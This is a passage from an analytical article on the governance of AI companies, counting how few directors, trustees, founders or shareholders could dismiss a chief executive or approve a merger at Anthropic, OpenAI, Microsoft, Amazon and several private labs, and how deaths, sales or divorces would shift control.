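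At Anthropic, there are three ways to dismiss Dario Amodei:

- Four directors can vote to dismiss him. The four whom the trust elects are the likeliest, because two of the other three are Amodei and his sister.
- The trustees can replace directors who refuse. Three trustees are a majority, but they are sure of only three board seats, because filling the fourth requires an additional approval, as Zinner noted.
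- Four of the seven founders can direct the founders' special share. At the next election they could replace Amodei as a director and fill all three general seats with his opponents. They would still need a director elected by the trust for a fourth vote, which makes five people.

The smallest group is therefore four directors. If the additional approval is a formality, it is three trustees.

A merger at Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The two Amodeis count toward both majorities. They need two more founders to win the shareholder vote and two more directors for a board majority, including at least one the trust elected. So six people must agree, or five if one of the other founders held the third general seat. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, pointed out that as few as four people could control the company's voting power, which is enough for the shareholder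 vote but not for the board's approval.

At OpenAI, six people who sit on both boards could approve a merger for the business and for the Foundation. Under Delaware's default rule, the merger would then need a majority of the shareholders' votes. If all shares have equal votes and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought more in March, the two together hold about 45%, so some other investors would also have to agree.

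### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon build AI models and supply computing power to other labs. Both have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, has less than a tenth of the votes. Microsoft's largest shareholders are index fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, and none is close to holding a majority of the votes.

A majority of the directors can dismiss Satya Nadella at Microsoft or Andy Jassy at Amazon. On a board of twelve, that takes seven people. Shareholders cannot dismiss either man directly and would have to replace directors first.

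They have never done so at either company, and it is rare at large American companies. Even boards seldom dismiss a chief executive. Lucian Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), found that large companies forced out about 2% of their chief executives a year. His model could explain this low rate only if the average board acted as though replacing a chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that apparent cost to the entrenchment of chief executives, not to real losses for shareholders.

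Investors can pressure a board without holding a majority of the votes. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct owned less than 1% of Microsoft and was pressing for change. Steve Ballmer announced his retirement as chief executive that August, and a week later Microsoft agreed to offer ValueAct a board seat. Ballmer presented his retirement as his own decision, so it is unclear how much the pressure mattered.

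In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to replace three of the company's twelve directors. The chief executive kept his job. At Disney in 2004, about 43% of the votes went against re-electing Michael Eisner. The board removed him as chair that day, but he remained chief executive for another year and a half.

These campaigns were public and mostly concerned performance or strategy. Similar campaigns would be a poor defense against secret use of a model, because shareholders would first have to learn of it and then persuade the index funds that it mattered.

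A chief executive with dispersed owners may therefore be freer from day to day than Sundar Pichai is at Alphabet. Two shareholders can replace Alphabet's board if they agree, and they know the company well enough to notice a strange order from Pichai. Nadella at Microsoft and Jassy at Amazon have no such shareholders, although Bezos has a great deal of informal influence at Amazon. But unlike Musk, neither chief executive can stop the directors from dismissing him, and unlike Zuckerberg, neither can replace them afterward.

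### Three private labs

Mira Murati founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. *The Information* and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Early members of the team reportedly also held shares with 100 times the normal votes and had agreed to let Murati vote those shares.

When a charter gives a director extra votes, Delaware law also counts the attendance required for a valid board meeting in votes rather than people. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware company and has no stricter rule, Murati may be able to hold a valid board meeting by herself. The smallest controlling group would then be one person for nearly every order, and no investor could change that by persuading the other directors.

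Murati's weighted vote did not keep her team together. In January 2026 the company parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI with two colleagues. Murati had seen in 2023 how much pressure the threat of resignations could put on a board with full legal authority, and a weighted vote does not protect against that threat.

Much less is public about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross left in the middle of 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive. CNBC reported that Meta had tried to buy the company and that Sutskever turned it down. He evidently had a lot of say over a sale, but the report doesn't establish whether he could have refused one against his investors' wishes. In 2017 Sutskever had warned Musk against a structure that could give one person absolute control of AGI, but his own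 company has not explained how its shares vote, so any count of how many people must agree there is uncertain.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of it through other companies in 2024, according to Chinese corporate records that several news organizations reported. Chinese company law generally requires two-thirds of the votes for the biggest decisions, such as mergers and changes to the company's articles, so Liang could make them alone. Issuing ordinary shares to new investors would dilute his stake, but he would keep two-thirds unless the new shares made up more than a fifth of the enlarged company.

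Liang also has to consider the Chinese government, which can influence him without owning shares. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Repeated technical problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, officials influenced how the company used its computers, the kind of decision that shareholders and directors seldom vote on.

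### When several people act as one

The seven founders who direct Anthropic's special share left OpenAI in 2020. Some of them met more than a decade ago, and the group has stayed united since, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Two of them are siblings. Counting them as seven independent voters may therefore exaggerate how widely they share power.

Even a small alliance can make a founder much more likely to win a vote. Suppose the seven founders disagree about something, and each is equally likely to vote either way. A founder who votes independently needs at least three of the other six on the same side to win, which happens 66% of the time. If the two Amodeis always vote together, they need at least two of the other five, and they win 81% of the time. Real votes aren't random, though, and the founders probably agree on most things before they vote, in which case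 all seven vote the same way.

But the same history could make them better at restraining one another. Colleagues of ten years may notice a change in someone's behavior, and may be able to raise it without fearing for their jobs. Murati's evidence against Altman came from working closely with him. Counting how many people must agree doesn't show whether those who know a leader well would be loyal or alarmed.

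Anthropic's trustees raise a similar problem. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trustees depend on the company for much of what they know, and they are not publicly known to have removed a director. If they and their directors always deferred to Amodei, their power to dismiss him would be only formal. Similarly, if a majority of OpenAI's directors deferred to Altman, most of the fives and sixes in the table would become ones.

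Deference can end suddenly, though. OpenAI's directors supervised Altman for years before four of them dismissed him. People are better off holding a legal right they never use than having to create one in a crisis.

A larger group can also make it harder to know whom to blame, because each member can point to the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. In 2026, one of the trust's seats on Anthropic's board stayed empty for months. The trustees were jointly responsible for filling it, and the public cannot tell whether one of them caused the delay. By contrast, Elon Musk is clearly responsible for SpaceX's decision to buy xAI.

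Knowing who is responsible helps only if that person can face consequences. Reuters reported that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of the company, so his indirect share of the maximum payment is about $2.4 billion. The other shareholders, most of whom have been voting to end his control, bear the rest. Regulators, journalists and voters can still put pressure on one famous founder more easily than on a committee. This is the best argument for a single visible controller, though it is weakest where the founder's actions are secret.

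### When a founder dies, leaves, sells or divorces

The firms' succession rules can suddenly change these counts. The next table compares who could choose most of the board after each event. For Alphabet, we assume the event affects only one of the two founders. OpenAI has no founder with special votes, so we use Altman.

| Firm | Dies | Leaves the job but keeps any shares | Sells all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
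| Meta | 1: a successor Zuckerberg has named | 1: Zuckerberg | No controller |
| Alphabet | Possibly 1 for nine months, then no controller | 2: Page and Brin | No controller |
| SpaceX | Musk's heirs | 1: Musk | The other Class B holders |
| OpenAI | 6 Foundation directors | 6 Foundation directors | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | 3 trustees, with extra approval for one seat | 3 trustees, with the same approval | 3 trustees, with the same approval |

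Facebook warned in its 2012 prospectus that if Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control could pass to a person or entity he had chosen. He could also resign as chief executive and keep his votes. A 2016 plan for non-voting shares, which the company later abandoned, would have ended his special votes if he stopped leading Facebook.

Alphabet's founders cannot leave their ten-vote shares to their heirs. Under the rules Google adopted before its 2004 listing, a founder's Class B shares become ordinary ones at death, but a founder may arrange for the other to vote them for up to nine months afterward. If Brin had made this arrangement and died, Page alone would hold their joint majority of nearly 53% during that period. After that he would have about 35% of the votes, and nobody would control the company.

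SpaceX's charter has no such limit, and family members who receive Class B shares keep ten votes per share. Who controlled the board after Musk's death would depend on how he divided his shares. If he left the 3.9 billion shares he holds outright to ten heirs equally, and the unearned ones lapsed, six heirs together could elect most of the board. If he left all the shares to a trust with a single trustee, that trustee, perhaps someone unknown to the public, could do so alone.

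If Musk left his job, he would have to give up his unearned shares, but he would still have about 78% of the votes. If he also sold his remaining shares, the other Class B holders, who own less than 4% of the company, would choose five of the eight directors, so control would not pass to the public.

If Musk sold some of his shares, he could lose the power to approve a merger alone well before he lost control of the board. Texas normally requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger unless the charter sets a lower figure. Musk could sell 3.8 billion Class B shares before losing his majority, but by the same calculation only about 2.5 billion before falling below two-thirds.

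When a founder of Anthropic dies or leaves, it barely affects who chooses most of the board. But as more founders go, fewer have to agree on how to use the founders' share, until that share ends. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust would still have to work through its directors, but founders could no longer join the employees to overrule it.

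A divorce can leave one spouse owning shares that the other votes. When Jeff Bezos and MacKenzie Scott divorced in 2019, she received a quarter of their Amazon stock, about 4% of the company, and he kept the right to vote it. That right did not extend to shares she later sold on the market or gave to charities, so it has covered fewer shares over time.

A transfer matters more when a founder holds supervoting shares, because the shares can lose their extra votes when they change hands. If a settlement gave someone else half of Zuckerberg's Class B shares and those shares converted to ordinary ones, his voting power would fall from about 61% to 42%. If Musk gave up half of the Class B shares he owns outright and they kept their ten votes each, he would still have 57% of the class and could choose most of the board. An Anthropic founder could lose most of their wealth in a settlement and still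 have one vote in seven, as long as they kept enough shares to remain a member of the Founder LLC.
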